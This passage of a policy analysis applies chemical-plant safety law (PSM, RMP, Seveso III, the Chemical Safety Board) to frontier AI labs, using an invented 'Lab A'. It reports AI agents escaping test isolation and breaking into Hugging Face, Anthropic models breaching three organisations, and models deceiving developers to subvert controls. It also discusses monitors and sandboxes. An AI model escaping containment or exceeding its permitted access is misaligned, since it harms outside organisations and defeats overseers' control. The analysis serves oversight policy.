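Few people can judge a frontier lab's safeguards, and the labs pay most of them well. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI when he wrote *What Should Be Done*, argues for private auditors licensed by the government, because government pay scales and purchasing rules would make it hard to hire experts and buy computing power. He accepts that these auditors would at first mostly check labs against the labs' own frameworks, but says nobody yet knows how to write a better standard. Khan suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs.

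The cost need not be an obstacle. In an invented example, 20 inspectors at $500,000 each, including computing, would cost $10 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $1.5 billion that Lab A spends on research. Fees on the British model could cover this, though a government would still have to allow salaries high enough to attract the inspectors.

The number of inspectors matters as well as their pay. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The sampling calculation partly supports him, since it suggests that a small team can find common lapses but would probably miss rare ones.

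Inspectors may also become too close to the people they inspect, a problem known as regulatory capture. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. These rules deal with money and future jobs, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who evaluates them. The British charging system shows that a company can pay for its inspection without choosing the inspector.

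### Secrets and security

Under PSM, an employer must give all necessary information, including trade secrets, to the people who analyse hazards, write procedures, investigate incidents and audit compliance. The employer may require them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Workers and their representatives can also see trade secrets in the hazard analysis, subject to similar conditions. OSHA's inspectors have access under a separate law, and federal officials who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime.

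Anthropic is stricter than this and excludes model architecture from METR's access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers, and that it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong reason. The worry is reasonable, since METR now assesses OpenAI too. But some architectures make a model's reasoning harder to read, and an evaluator judging whether monitors can catch a deceptive model would need to know that. To settle disputes over published reports, Khan suggests that the lab file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator, who could check whether the redactions were justified.

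Physical security is a greater problem at AI labs than at chemical plants, because somebody with enough access could copy a model. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public infrastructure, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Testing can cause an accident too. OpenAI reported in August that its models had accessed the public internet during outside testers' cyber evaluations, which used weaker safeguards than normal. In one case, the UK's AI Security Institute allowed internet access on purpose. In another, the testing company Irregular intended to isolate the models. A drafter could apply PSM's contractor rules to such testers.

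In its July pilot, OpenAI limited these risks by supplying the evaluators' devices and keeping the devices on its premises. Escorts let the company see what the inspector is looking at, which makes a surprise check difficult. An inspector at Lab A could instead have unescorted, read-only access to permissions, change forms and monitoring records on a machine that stays in the building. Most of the work would not require a copy of the model, but tests of the model's abilities would. The inspector could run those tests on Lab A's own computers.

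## Planning for emergencies and reporting accidents

Inspection makes accidents less likely but does not rule them out, so hazardous-site law also requires operators and public authorities to prepare for accidents and to report and investigate any that happen. Many of these duties protect people outside the site and are based on the assumption that harm weakens with distance. But an AI agent that escaped from a lab would travel over networks, so a hospital abroad could be as exposed as the office next door.

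### Emergency plans inside and outside the site

Under the European Union's directive, the operator of an upper-tier site writes an internal emergency plan for the site, consulting its staff, including long-term subcontractors. The authorities write an external plan for the surrounding area, consulting the public, and must finish it within two years of receiving the necessary information from the operator. Both must review and test their plans at least every three years.

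The emergency plans take effect when a major accident happens, or when an uncontrolled event could reasonably be expected to lead to one.

By 2022, 96% of upper-tier sites had an external plan or an official exemption, usually because no accident would reach beyond the site boundary. But authorities had not tested 21% of the existing plans in the previous three years, according to the European Commission. Governments mostly blamed the pandemic, and some also cited a lack of staff, money or information from operators.

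Lab A's internal plan would be fairly easy to write. It would name the people who are allowed to pause the agents, and explain how to disconnect the computers, preserve the records and restore a clean copy of the research code. The external plan is harder, because nobody can list everyone an escaped agent might reach. But Lab A can list the organisations most exposed, such as the services its agents hold passwords for and the companies that host its software. Each would name an emergency contact who can be reached at night, and would know in advance how to recognise Lab A's traffic and cancel its passwords.

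An agreement with the cloud provider would be just as useful, because the provider can cut a group of computers off from the internet without using any system that Lab A's agents could have altered. The two companies would settle beforehand who may request this, how the provider checks that the request is genuine, how quickly it must act and which records it must keep. The checks matter because a forged request could halt Lab A's work for hours. Cutting the connection would not stop copies of the model already running elsewhere.

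Three years between tests would be too long for a company whose agents change every month. Lab A could practise the disconnection every quarter and time it.

### Land use, neighbours and public information

European governments must consider major accidents when they decide where to allow new hazardous sites, and when they approve homes, roads or public places near existing ones. Over the long term, they must keep an appropriate distance between these sites and housing. If a site is already too close, its operator may have to add technical safeguards.

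The nearest AI equivalent of land-use planning is a rule about what else can share a lab's computers. Cloud companies run many customers' work in the same data centre, so a provider might host a hospital's records on the same equipment as Lab A's agents. A separation rule could require different machines, networks and administrator accounts for Lab A and for essential services. It would bind the provider as well as the lab, much as a town is not allowed to approve a school beside a chlorine depot. But agents can reach most outside systems over the open internet, where such a rule wouldn't help, so land-use planning is a poor match overall.

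The duties on neighbouring sites fit better, because AI labs that share software or a hosting company are in effect neighbours. Neighbouring chemical operators must take each other's hazards into account in their safety reports and emergency plans, and cooperate in informing nearby sites that the directive does not cover. If one lab's agents damaged a software library that another lab installs automatically, the second lab's training runs could go wrong even though no agent had entered its network. Competitors would be reluctant to share details, but they could exchange only warnings and information about shared suppliers.

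Every Seveso site must publish its name, location and activity, the dangerous substances it holds and the date of its last inspection. People, schools and hospitals that could be affected by an accident at an upper-tier site must also receive safety instructions at least every five years, without having to ask. These instructions went out for 96% of upper-tier sites in 2022, up from 91% in the previous reporting period.

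Residents near a chemical plant can go indoors and close the windows, but ordinary internet users could do very little about an escaped agent, and Lab A could not identify everyone at risk. The instructions would therefore have to go to the exposed organisations. The general public would still benefit from the basic entry, because nobody outside an AI lab can currently look up what it holds or when an independent inspector last visited.

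### How far the worst accident could reach

The EPA's RMP rule requires American operators to calculate a worst-case release. For a toxic gas, the operator assumes that the largest single vessel or pipe loses its entire contents in ten minutes, in calm weather that disperses the gas slowly. It then works out how far the gas would travel before it was dilute enough for nearly everyone to breathe for an hour without serious lasting harm. The operator draws a circle with that radius around the plant and estimates how many people live inside it.

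The operator may count passive safeguards, such as a wall around the tank, if they would survive the accident. It may not count alarms, sprays or shut-off valves that need power or a person to work them. In a separate calculation for a more likely accident, the operator may include these active safeguards.

For flammable substances, the EPA's guidance offers a formula:

D = 17 × (0.1 × W × E)^(1/3)

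D is the distance in metres at which the blast can damage houses, W is the weight of fuel in kilograms and E is the fuel's energy per kilogram relative to TNT. The factor of 0.1 assumes that a tenth of the fuel contributes to the explosion. For 50,000 kilograms of propane, which has about 9.9 times the energy of TNT per kilogram, the distance is about 620 metres. Doubling the propane increases the distance to only about 790 metres, because of the cube root.

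An attack over a network doesn't fade in this way, but Lab A could still make a similar calculation. Suppose its 12,000 agents all escaped, each tried one outside system a minute, and one attempt in 10,000 succeeded. (These figures are invented.) The agents would enter 1.2 systems a minute. The number of systems entered would depend mainly on how long the agents kept running and how fast they could make attempts:

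| Assumption | Outside systems entered |
|---|---|
| Monitor stops the agents after 30 minutes | 36 |
| Monitor fails, and somebody outside notices after 24 hours | 1,728 |
| Monitor fails, but a fixed limit allows only 120 attempts a minute in total | 17 in 24 hours |

In RMP terms, the monitor is an active safeguard, so a worst-case analysis would exclude it. A limit built into network equipment that the agents cannot change resembles the wall around the tank, so Lab A could count it in the analysis. The estimate is crude, since agents that shared what they learned might succeed more often over time. But it would give Lab A and the authority a reason to prefer fixed limits to another monitor.

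Under the EPA's Risk Management Program (RMP), a site's worst-case scenario covers only its largest vessel, because two tanks rarely fail together. Lab A should count all its agents in its own worst case, since they run on the same model and may share the same fault.

The results would need some secrecy. Since 1999, American law has restricted publication of the RMP worst-case results because of fears that terrorists would use them, though the public can read them in federal reading rooms. A published list of the organisations most exposed to Lab A could also help an attacker.

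### Reporting chemical accidents and near misses

After a major accident, a Seveso operator must inform the authority as soon as practicable. The operator must describe the circumstances, the substances involved, the likely effects and the emergency measures, and then explain how it will prevent a recurrence. If an investigation later uncovers facts that alter this account, the operator must correct it. The authority collects the information needed to analyse the technical, organisational and managerial causes, makes recommendations and informs people who are likely to be affected.

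Governments have up to a year to report the accident to eMARS, the European accident database, although they may delay their analysis if it could affect a court case. Annex VI of the directive sets out which accidents must be reported. The right-hand column below lists suggested equivalents for AI, none of which are in any law.

| Annex VI criterion | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| At least 5% of the upper-tier quantity of a substance | A set number of agents acting outside their permitted environment |
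| A death, six people in hospital from the site, or one from outside it | The same, plus any outside organisation whose systems the agents entered without permission |
| Damage of €2 million on site or €500,000 outside | The same sums, including the cost of investigation and repair |
| People evacuated or confined for more than two hours, with at least 500 person-hours in total | No obvious equivalent |
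| Water, power, gas or telephone cut for more than two hours, with at least 1,000 person-hours in total | Loss of an essential online service, with a higher figure |
| Effects in another country | Agents entering systems in another country |

The European Union calculates person-hours by multiplying the number of people affected by the number of hours. If 200 people stay indoors for three hours, the total is 600 and the accident qualifies. If 80 people stay indoors for six hours, the total is 480 and the accident does not qualify unless it meets another criterion. The threshold of 1,000 person-hours for essential services would have to be much higher for AI, because an outage at an online service with 100,000 users would pass it almost immediately.

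Under Annex VI, governments "should" also report smaller accidents and near misses that they consider of particular technical interest. They reported 24 near misses for 2019 to 2022, across more than 11,000 sites. Near misses must happen far more often, so operators can learn about particular failures from the database but can't use it to tell how often safeguards fail. Reports usually appear six months to two years after the event.

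The American PSM rule is stronger on near misses. An employer must investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release, and must begin within 48 hours. The investigation team must include someone who knows the process, and a contractor's employee if the contractor's work was involved. The team must report the causes and its recommendations. The employer must resolve the recommendations and keep the report for five years. But the report stays in the company's files unless OSHA asks for it, so other plants do not learn from it as they would from a report in eMARS.

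A good AI rule would combine the 48-hour investigation with a shared database and define a near miss narrowly. Anthropic's monitor blocked more than 20,000 actions in August 2026. If each block counted, the company would have filed over 600 reports a day. The rule could instead count only events in which at least one safeguard failed. In the earlier example of ten escape attempts a year and a sandbox that fails one time in ten, Lab A would file about one report a year. If the sandbox and the monitor shared a fifth of their failures, about a quarter of those reports would describe actual accidents. From the others, the regulator would learn that the sandbox was weak before anyone outside was harmed.

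### Deadlines for AI incidents

AI laws set shorter reporting deadlines than Seveso III, which gives governments a year. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide by Kodama and Chen, lists the main deadlines.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53, where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
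| RAISE (New York, from 2027) | New York State | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The Code also requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must include the chain of events and the root cause. These duties are close to those a Seveso operator has to its regulator, though the Code binds only companies that sign it.

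California's SB 53 is narrower. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million. The reports are exempt from public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised, combined information. Other labs would therefore learn less than chemical operators do from the EU's eMARS database, which includes the causes and lessons of each accident.

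SB 53's time limits start when a lab discovers an incident, whereas a Seveso operator's duty and PSM's 48 hours start when the accident happens. A chemical operator usually notices an explosion, but a lab may not notice what its agents have done. If the limit starts only at discovery, a lab that monitors poorly has longer to report an incident than one that monitors well.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

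In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. A law that applies only to released models would not have covered it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
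|---|---|
| May | The behaviour behind the attack emerges in OpenAI's research environment |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers publish their reports |

These dates come largely from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that it had caused it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation to ask it to cancel some of OpenAI's credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

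OpenAI told the public within a day of understanding what had happened. SB 53's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, and RAISE's 72-hour deadline, had the law been in force, on 23 July. Shorter deadlines would have made no difference, because the delay was in discovering the incident. An emergency contact might have shortened that delay by a few days if Hugging Face had suspected that the traffic came from OpenAI. A register of the addresses and accounts that labs use could help identify such traffic, although it might not cover agents that had taken over other people's systems.

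It is also unclear whether SB 53 required a report. Nobody appears to have died or been injured, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. That category excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but the agents were taking a hacking test, so the exclusion might not cover them. OpenAI could still dispute that the agents had deceived it or that the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU Code's deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach fits the facts more easily, if the Code covers internal models.

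Annex VI's numerical criteria might have missed the attack too. There were no injuries, and whether the damage passed €500,000 would depend on how the companies priced their investigations. A quantity rule set at 5% of the upper-tier threshold, as in Annex VI, could also have missed it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The invented scheme for Lab A sets an upper-tier threshold of 25,000 agents for its most dangerous class of model, so the attack would have had to involve 1,250 agents to count. The near-miss clause would have covered it, as would a rule that any unauthorised entry into an outsider's system is reportable.

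A near-miss rule could have been most useful in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company called the result a failure of alignment as much as of security. A PSM-style duty would have required the company to start investigating within 48 hours and to resolve what it found, because an escape from a test environment could reasonably have led to an attack. The investigators might still have underestimated the problem, but OpenAI would have had a written report, and an authority could later have asked what the company did about it.

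### Incidents that surfaced months later

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured security tests. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency reports that the tests dated back to April and that a harmful software package published by one model ran on 15 systems. The public therefore learned of the earliest events about three months after they happened. The disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face announced that it had been breached and nine days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for that breach.

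If the tests mistakenly gave the models access to real systems, it is hard to say that the models subverted Anthropic's controls, so SB 53 probably would not have required a report. Annex VI's injury thresholds would not have applied either, and a package on 15 systems might not have caused enough damage to meet the €500,000 threshold. A chemical regulator would probably still find the case instructive, because another lab could also have a test environment that connects to real targets. OpenAI's outside testers had a similar problem with internet access the same summer.

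The Australian government learned only months afterwards about a 2026 AI incident involving its Medicare portal. SB 53 requires developers to report to Californian officials, or to an appropriate authority in an emergency, but not to the organisation whose systems were affected. Seveso III requires the authority to inform the people likely to be affected. It also requires governments to warn each other about upper-tier sites where an accident could have effects across a border, as an accident at almost any large AI lab could. A law for AI labs could require the developer to notify the affected organisation directly, at the same time as the regulator, because the organisation may need to change passwords or check its records at once.

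Drafters could start the reporting period when the lab's own monitoring first flags an event as serious, whether or not an employee has read the alert. Starting it at the accident would be too harsh on a lab that could not have known. Labs might respond to a rule based on alerts by making their monitors less sensitive, so inspectors would have to test the monitors as well.

### Who investigates

In the United States, OSHA and the EPA mainly investigate whether a company broke their rules. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in 1990 to find the causes of accidents, including causes that no rule covers, and modelled it on the board that investigates plane crashes. WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026) reports that the CSB has fewer than 50 staff and has made more than 1,000 recommendations. The CSB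 can enter a site and demand documents, but it cannot fine anyone. Nobody may use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it a little easier for companies to be candid.

Such an investigation can uncover earlier warnings. In May 2026, a tank failure at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killed 11 people. Three months later, investigators reported that an inspection contractor had judged the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months before it failed, according to Scripps News' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). As at OpenAI, there had been a warning, and investigators will want to know who received it and why the tank stayed in use.

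The Board's weakness is that companies can ignore its recommendations. After an explosion at a resin plant in Ohio killed one worker in April 2021, the Board sent the owner, Yenkin-Majestic, five recommendations in 2023. Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion* (2026) reports that the company did not reply to them, or to further letters in February and September 2026. The Board sent the September letter nine days after the company pleaded guilty to federal criminal charges over the accident. Prosecutors were able to hold the company responsible for the accident, but no agency made it adopt the recommendations.

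The Board also depends on Congress to survive. In April 2026 the White House proposed closing it, arguing that it duplicates other agencies' work. This was the sixth such proposal since 2017, according to Safety+Health (2026). A House subcommittee approved $8.2 million for the 2027 fiscal year, about 41% less than the Board's $14 million budget for 2026. A House committee then voted to keep the full $14 million, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). In September a stopgap law extended funding for federal agencies until 11 December 2026 or until Congress passed a full budget, whichever came first (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). The Board therefore still existed in late 2026 but had no settled budget for the fiscal year.

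AI has no equivalent board, and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's consent. Two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI commissioned the work and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The researchers wrote 91 pages and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted a removal.

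That is a good result for six days' work, but the dates seriously restricted the review. The behaviour had emerged in May, so the period under review left out the weeks in which OpenAI could have prevented the attack. An investigator as independent as the CSB would have set its own dates and probably started with the warnings, because root-cause investigations usually end up examining how management responded to them.

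METR has since called for independent investigations that go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would first establish the facts, including which models were involved, which safeguards were working, and whether the agents deceived people or cooperated with each other. They would then look for the cause, such as a training run that had rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would remove it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests narrower early reports to give the public the basic facts sooner.

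Fast accident reports matter more in AI than in chemicals. The CSB took about two and a half years to issue its recommendations on the Ohio explosion, and they would still have helped a resin plant of the same design. An AI lab would have replaced its models several times by then. The METR report appeared 44 days after the attack, soon enough to influence the next training run.

An AI board would need the power to see training records, and labs would have to preserve them, because the cause of an accident may lie in a run that ended months earlier. The board could be small, with a budget the size of the CSB's, which would be less than 1% of the $1.5 billion that the fictional Lab A spends on research each year. To avoid the Ohio problem, the board could send its recommendations to the inspecting authority as well as to the lab. Under a rule like Article 17 of Seveso III, the authority would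 then have to make sure the lab took any necessary remedial measures, and it could close part of the site if the lab refused.

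## Whether hazardous-site rules have reduced accidents

Accident reports are also the main evidence on whether hazardous-site rules work. Major accidents are rare at covered sites in Europe, and accidents have become less common at covered sites in the United States, but it is much harder to show that the rules are the reason.

### The European record

The Seveso III directive covered 11,059 sites in 2022. Governments had published 87 events in the eMARS database for 2019 to 2022. The European Commission put the average at 22 major accidents a year and concluded that the directive "significantly contributes" to keeping them rare. Its news article, *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), gives the average as "under 22" and says that accidents are doing less damage.

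The figure of 22 a year is 87 events divided by four years, but 24 of those events were near misses and the Commission classed one as "other". Only 62 met the directive's criteria for a major accident, or 15.5 a year. The lower average favours the directive, but the yearly figures are a bigger problem.

| Year | Major accidents | Deaths (from the Commission's chart) | Injuries (from the Commission's chart) |
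|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| 2020 | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| 2021 | 24 | 0 | 21 |
| 2022 | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Total | 62 | 24 | 96 |

The recorded fall to six accidents in 2022 is probably not real. The average for the previous three years was 18.7, and at that rate chance alone would produce a year with six or fewer accidents less than once in a thousand years. Late reports probably account for much of the fall, and the Commission's data also leave out accidents still under investigation. Without 2022, the average is nearly 19 a year.

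The casualty figures are also inconsistent. The chart's deaths add up to 24 and its injuries to 96, but the Commission's text gives 40 deaths and 155 injuries for the same period. The chart also weakens the claim about damage, since 15 of its 24 deaths occurred in 2022, the year with the fewest accidents.

Even perfect data would not show whether the rules have reduced accidents, because the Commission does not compare covered sites with other sites, or accident rates before and after the directive. Sites just below the thresholds would be a natural comparison, but the directive requires reports only of accidents at covered sites. The Commission reports an average of fewer than 30 major accidents a year between 2005 and 2022, but the countries and sites that the law covered changed several times in that period, and Britain, which had about 8% of the sites in 2018, has since left the EU.

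### Accident trends in the United States

American operators covered by RMP reported 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to loosen the rule. Registered sites also fell, from 12,396 to 11,510, but the accident rate still dropped about 41%, from 1.19 per 100 sites to 0.70. That drop is too large to be due to chance.

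European sites have about 0.14 major accidents per 100 sites a year, and the reported American rate is about five times as high. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because American operators must report a release that injures even one person, while the European criteria set a much higher threshold.

EPA's requirements for operators hardly changed during this decade. According to the agency, most of the new requirements it issued in 2017 never took effect, it rescinded or modified some of them in 2019, and it restored many in 2024. Operators do not have to comply with most of the 2024 requirements until May 2027. New rules therefore can't explain the fall in accidents. The original 1996 rule could have kept reducing accidents as operators became better at following it, but newer equipment could also have helped, and the agency credits technological advances. Some of the 886 sites that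 left the register may have been among the more dangerous ones.

Petitioners who opposed the 2019 changes argued that recent accidents and new data undermined EPA's claim that accidents were declining. EPA (2020) acknowledged this argument in its reply. The American Chemistry Council, which represents the industry, credits "decades of success" with cutting incidents by 80%. That figure comes from an interested party, and a decline alone doesn't show what caused it.

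### What researchers have been able to measure

Reliable estimates of how many accidents RMP or PSM has prevented are hard to find. *Drivers of accident preparedness and safety*, by a University of Pennsylvania team with EPA support, draws on the accident histories that operators had to file under RMP, covering 1994 to 2000, and includes a "preliminary assessment" of the rule. The data help identify which kinds of plant have accidents, but operators had until 1999 to comply, so the records cover about five years before the rule applied and only about one year after, which is too short for a convincing comparison.

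*Accident Epidemiology*, which summarises later work by the EPA and the Wharton School, reports that the areas a worst-case toxic release could reach had shrunk, as one would expect if operators had reduced their stocks of toxic chemicals. This is indirect evidence that the rule made sites safer, although some operators might have reduced their stocks anyway. The researchers also found a "Texas City effect", in which a few very large accidents, such as the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas, strongly influenced average severity. A rule might therefore prevent many small accidents without changing that average much, or appear extremely successful because it prevented one disaster.

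EPA has known for some time that its data are weak. Its evaluation of RMP (EPA, 2015) included a plan to improve the agency's records of accidents and inspections, and questions for a "statistically valid" pilot study.

The EPA has had to decide without such a study whether to require safer-technology analyses, in which an operator considers whether it could use a less dangerous chemical, keep less of it or simplify the process. New Jersey already had a similar requirement. In 2019 the EPA found that accident rates in places with such rules were no lower than national rates, and dropped its own requirement. In 2022 it pointed out that the relevant industries in New Jersey had only zero to two accidents a year, too few to support any conclusion. It brought the requirement back in 2024, relying on case studies, the views of the CSB and its own technical judgement.

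### The fight over the 2024 amendments

The 2024 amendments required refineries and chemical manufacturers to analyse safer technologies. A smaller group, such as plants that had recently had an accident, also had to adopt at least one practicable safety measure. The amendments also expanded independent audits and public information. The agency announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the amendments, and in February 2026 it proposed to cancel or weaken many of them. Under the proposal, only new processes would need the safer-technology analysis, and one option would require an independent audit after two accidents in five years instead of after one.

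EPA has drawn opposite conclusions from much the same view of the record. In its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* for the 2024 amendments, it said that RMP had been effective but that more was needed because major accidents were still happening. In 2026 it argued that the decline in accidents showed that many operators already had successful prevention programmes, and it now wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that a requirement has reduced accidents or would do so.

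In August 2026, the law firm Spencer Fane expected the EPA to issue a final rule later that year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The EPA does not appear to have done so by December 2026, so the 2024 amendments remain law, with most of their deadlines still to come.

### What the rules cost

Most figures for the cost of these rules are forecasts. Before the PSM rule took effect, OSHA estimated that it would cost $863.5 million a year at first. In 2026 the EPA estimated that its proposal would save companies $235–242 million a year, about 70% of it from no longer requiring plants to install safer measures. The agency also asked companies what they had already spent, so it evidently did not have complete figures. The European Commission's report has no estimate of compliance costs and describes safety as an investment.

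Dropping the requirements, as the EPA wants to do, would save an average of about $21,000 a year for each registered American site, though refineries and chemical plants would have borne most of the cost. If those requirements would have prevented a quarter of the 81 accidents in a year, which nobody can currently check, preventing each one would have cost about $12 million.

Whether that is good value depends on how severe the accidents are. RMP sites reported more than 1,500 accidents and nearly 60 deaths in the decade before 2017, according to Adhesives & Sealants Industry's *EPA Amends Risk Management Program for Chemical Facilities*. At that rate of about one death per 25 accidents, preventing 20 typical accidents a year would save about one life a year. It would also prevent injuries, since some 17,000 people were injured or sought medical treatment over the same period. Preventing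 a single disaster could change the result completely.

Paperwork on this scale would be a trivial expense for a company like the fictional Lab A, which has $1.5 billion a year for research. Delay would matter more, but the experience of chemical plants is little help in estimating how much a week's wait would hurt an AI developer.

### Texas City, a covered site that failed

On 23 March 2005 workers at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a unit that raised the octane of petrol. For more than three hours they failed to open a valve that should have drained liquid from a tower. The liquid, normally six and a half feet deep, rose to 158 feet while a badly calibrated instrument showed less than nine feet and falling, and a high-level alarm failed. The liquid then overflowed into a drum that vented to the open air. About 7,600 gallons shot out of the drum in under two minutes, and an idling truck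 ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

The refinery was subject to PSM, which should have led BP to find several of these problems. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that BP could not show that it had done a required study of the tower's pressure-relief system, and that the study was 13 years overdue. BP had investigated only three of eight known earlier releases from the same drum. One of the investigators concluded that the accident probably would not have happened if BP had thoroughly implemented the standard.

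This is good evidence that PSM's requirements were sound but poorly enforced. OSHA fined BP more than $21 million afterwards, according to the Department of Energy (2007), but its inspectors had made few full planned PSM inspections in the previous decade. If a company can ignore a rule for 13 years, the rule protects only people whose employers would have been fairly careful without it.

Managers had also made changes that the rule did not clearly cover. BP ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries in 1999. The refinery then cut the number of control-board operators in that area from two to one, and later gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. The board recommended that OSHA extend its management-of-change requirement to mergers, staffing and budget cuts. A similar rule for AI labs could have the same gap. If Lab A halved the staff who respond to alerts from its monitors,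 it would weaken an important safeguard without changing any software.

### Measuring the wrong things

At the board's urging, BP set up the independent Baker Panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker. Its members included Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases. The panel studied all five of BP's American refineries and found that the company had measured process safety mainly by injury rates (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). These rates covered common accidents such as slips and falls, and their improvement gave BP a "false sense of confidence" about explosions, which have different causes.

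The panel found similar problems elsewhere in BP's reporting. Audits mostly checked whether legally required systems existed, not whether they worked. The company's procedures probably led to under-reporting of near misses. Managers combined figures from different refineries as they passed them upwards, so information about a particular refinery could disappear before it reached senior executives. Yet some people in the company knew about the danger. A 2005 safety plan listed "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months" as a key risk.

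The panel recommended that BP track both lagging indicators, which count past accidents and other failures, and leading indicators, which show the condition of the safeguards. Overdue equipment inspections are a leading indicator because they can accumulate long before an explosion.

An AI lab could easily repeat BP's mistake. Suppose Lab A reported every quarter how rarely its public chatbot gave a harmful answer. That figure might improve steadily while the lab's internal agents acquired more permissions and its list of untested monitors grew, so it would be nearly useless for judging safety at the site, even if it measured the product's safety reasonably well.

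Publishing such lessons does not ensure that companies learn from them. *Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodríguez et al., 2011) argues that learning had failed to spread between organisations or even within them, and cites BP's own Deepwater Horizon oil spill in April 2010.

### Ten labs are too few

The European data show about 62 major accidents in 44,000 site-years, or roughly one per 700 site-years. If ten AI labs had accidents at the same rate, they would have one every 70 years between them. Even if a new law had no effect, there would be an 87% chance of no accident in its first ten years. If the law halved the risk, the chance would be 93%, so a decade without an accident would be weak evidence that the law worked.

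A regulator would need about 50 events before a law and 25 after it to be fairly sure that the law had halved a risk. If the law removed 90% of the risk, about 11 events before and one after would be enough. Both estimates allow a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect and a one-in-20 chance of seeing one that isn't there. The table shows how long ten labs would take to produce that many events.

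| What the regulator counts | Events a year at ten labs | Years of records needed before and again after, for a 50% cut | For a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major accidents at the European rate | 0.014 | About 3,500 | About 780 |
| Unauthorised entries into outside systems, if 2026 was typical | 4 | About 12 | About 3 |
| Near misses in which one safeguard failed, at Lab A's invented rate | 10 | 5 | About 1 |

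The second row is based on the four outside organisations whose systems OpenAI and Anthropic agents are known to have entered in the incidents disclosed that summer. The figure is rough because three of the four come from one disclosure and other labs may have had undetected incidents. Even so, it is far above the European rate for major accidents, so a law that nearly eliminated such AI incidents could show results within a few years.

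Before-and-after comparisons have other problems. Legislators usually act after a bad year, and accidents often fall back to normal after a bad year anyway. A new reporting requirement would also increase the number of known incidents at first, so a good law could appear to make things worse. Over the same period, AI agents would be growing more capable and more numerous.

The EPA's 2026 standard calls for specific data showing that a requirement reduces accidents. That is reasonable for a programme with more than 11,000 sites and almost 30 years of records. But if only major accidents counted as data, applying the standard to ten AI labs would rule out nearly any safety law, including ones that worked.

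### Better measures for AI labs

A regulator would get far more data from testing safeguards than from accidents. If Lab A's sandbox failed in 10% of staged escape attempts and a new rule reduced that to 5%, about 430 tests before the change and 430 after would usually be enough to detect the improvement. A lab could run that many in days. The regulator could also apply the rule to five labs a year before the other five and compare their results, which would provide the comparison group that the European figures lack.

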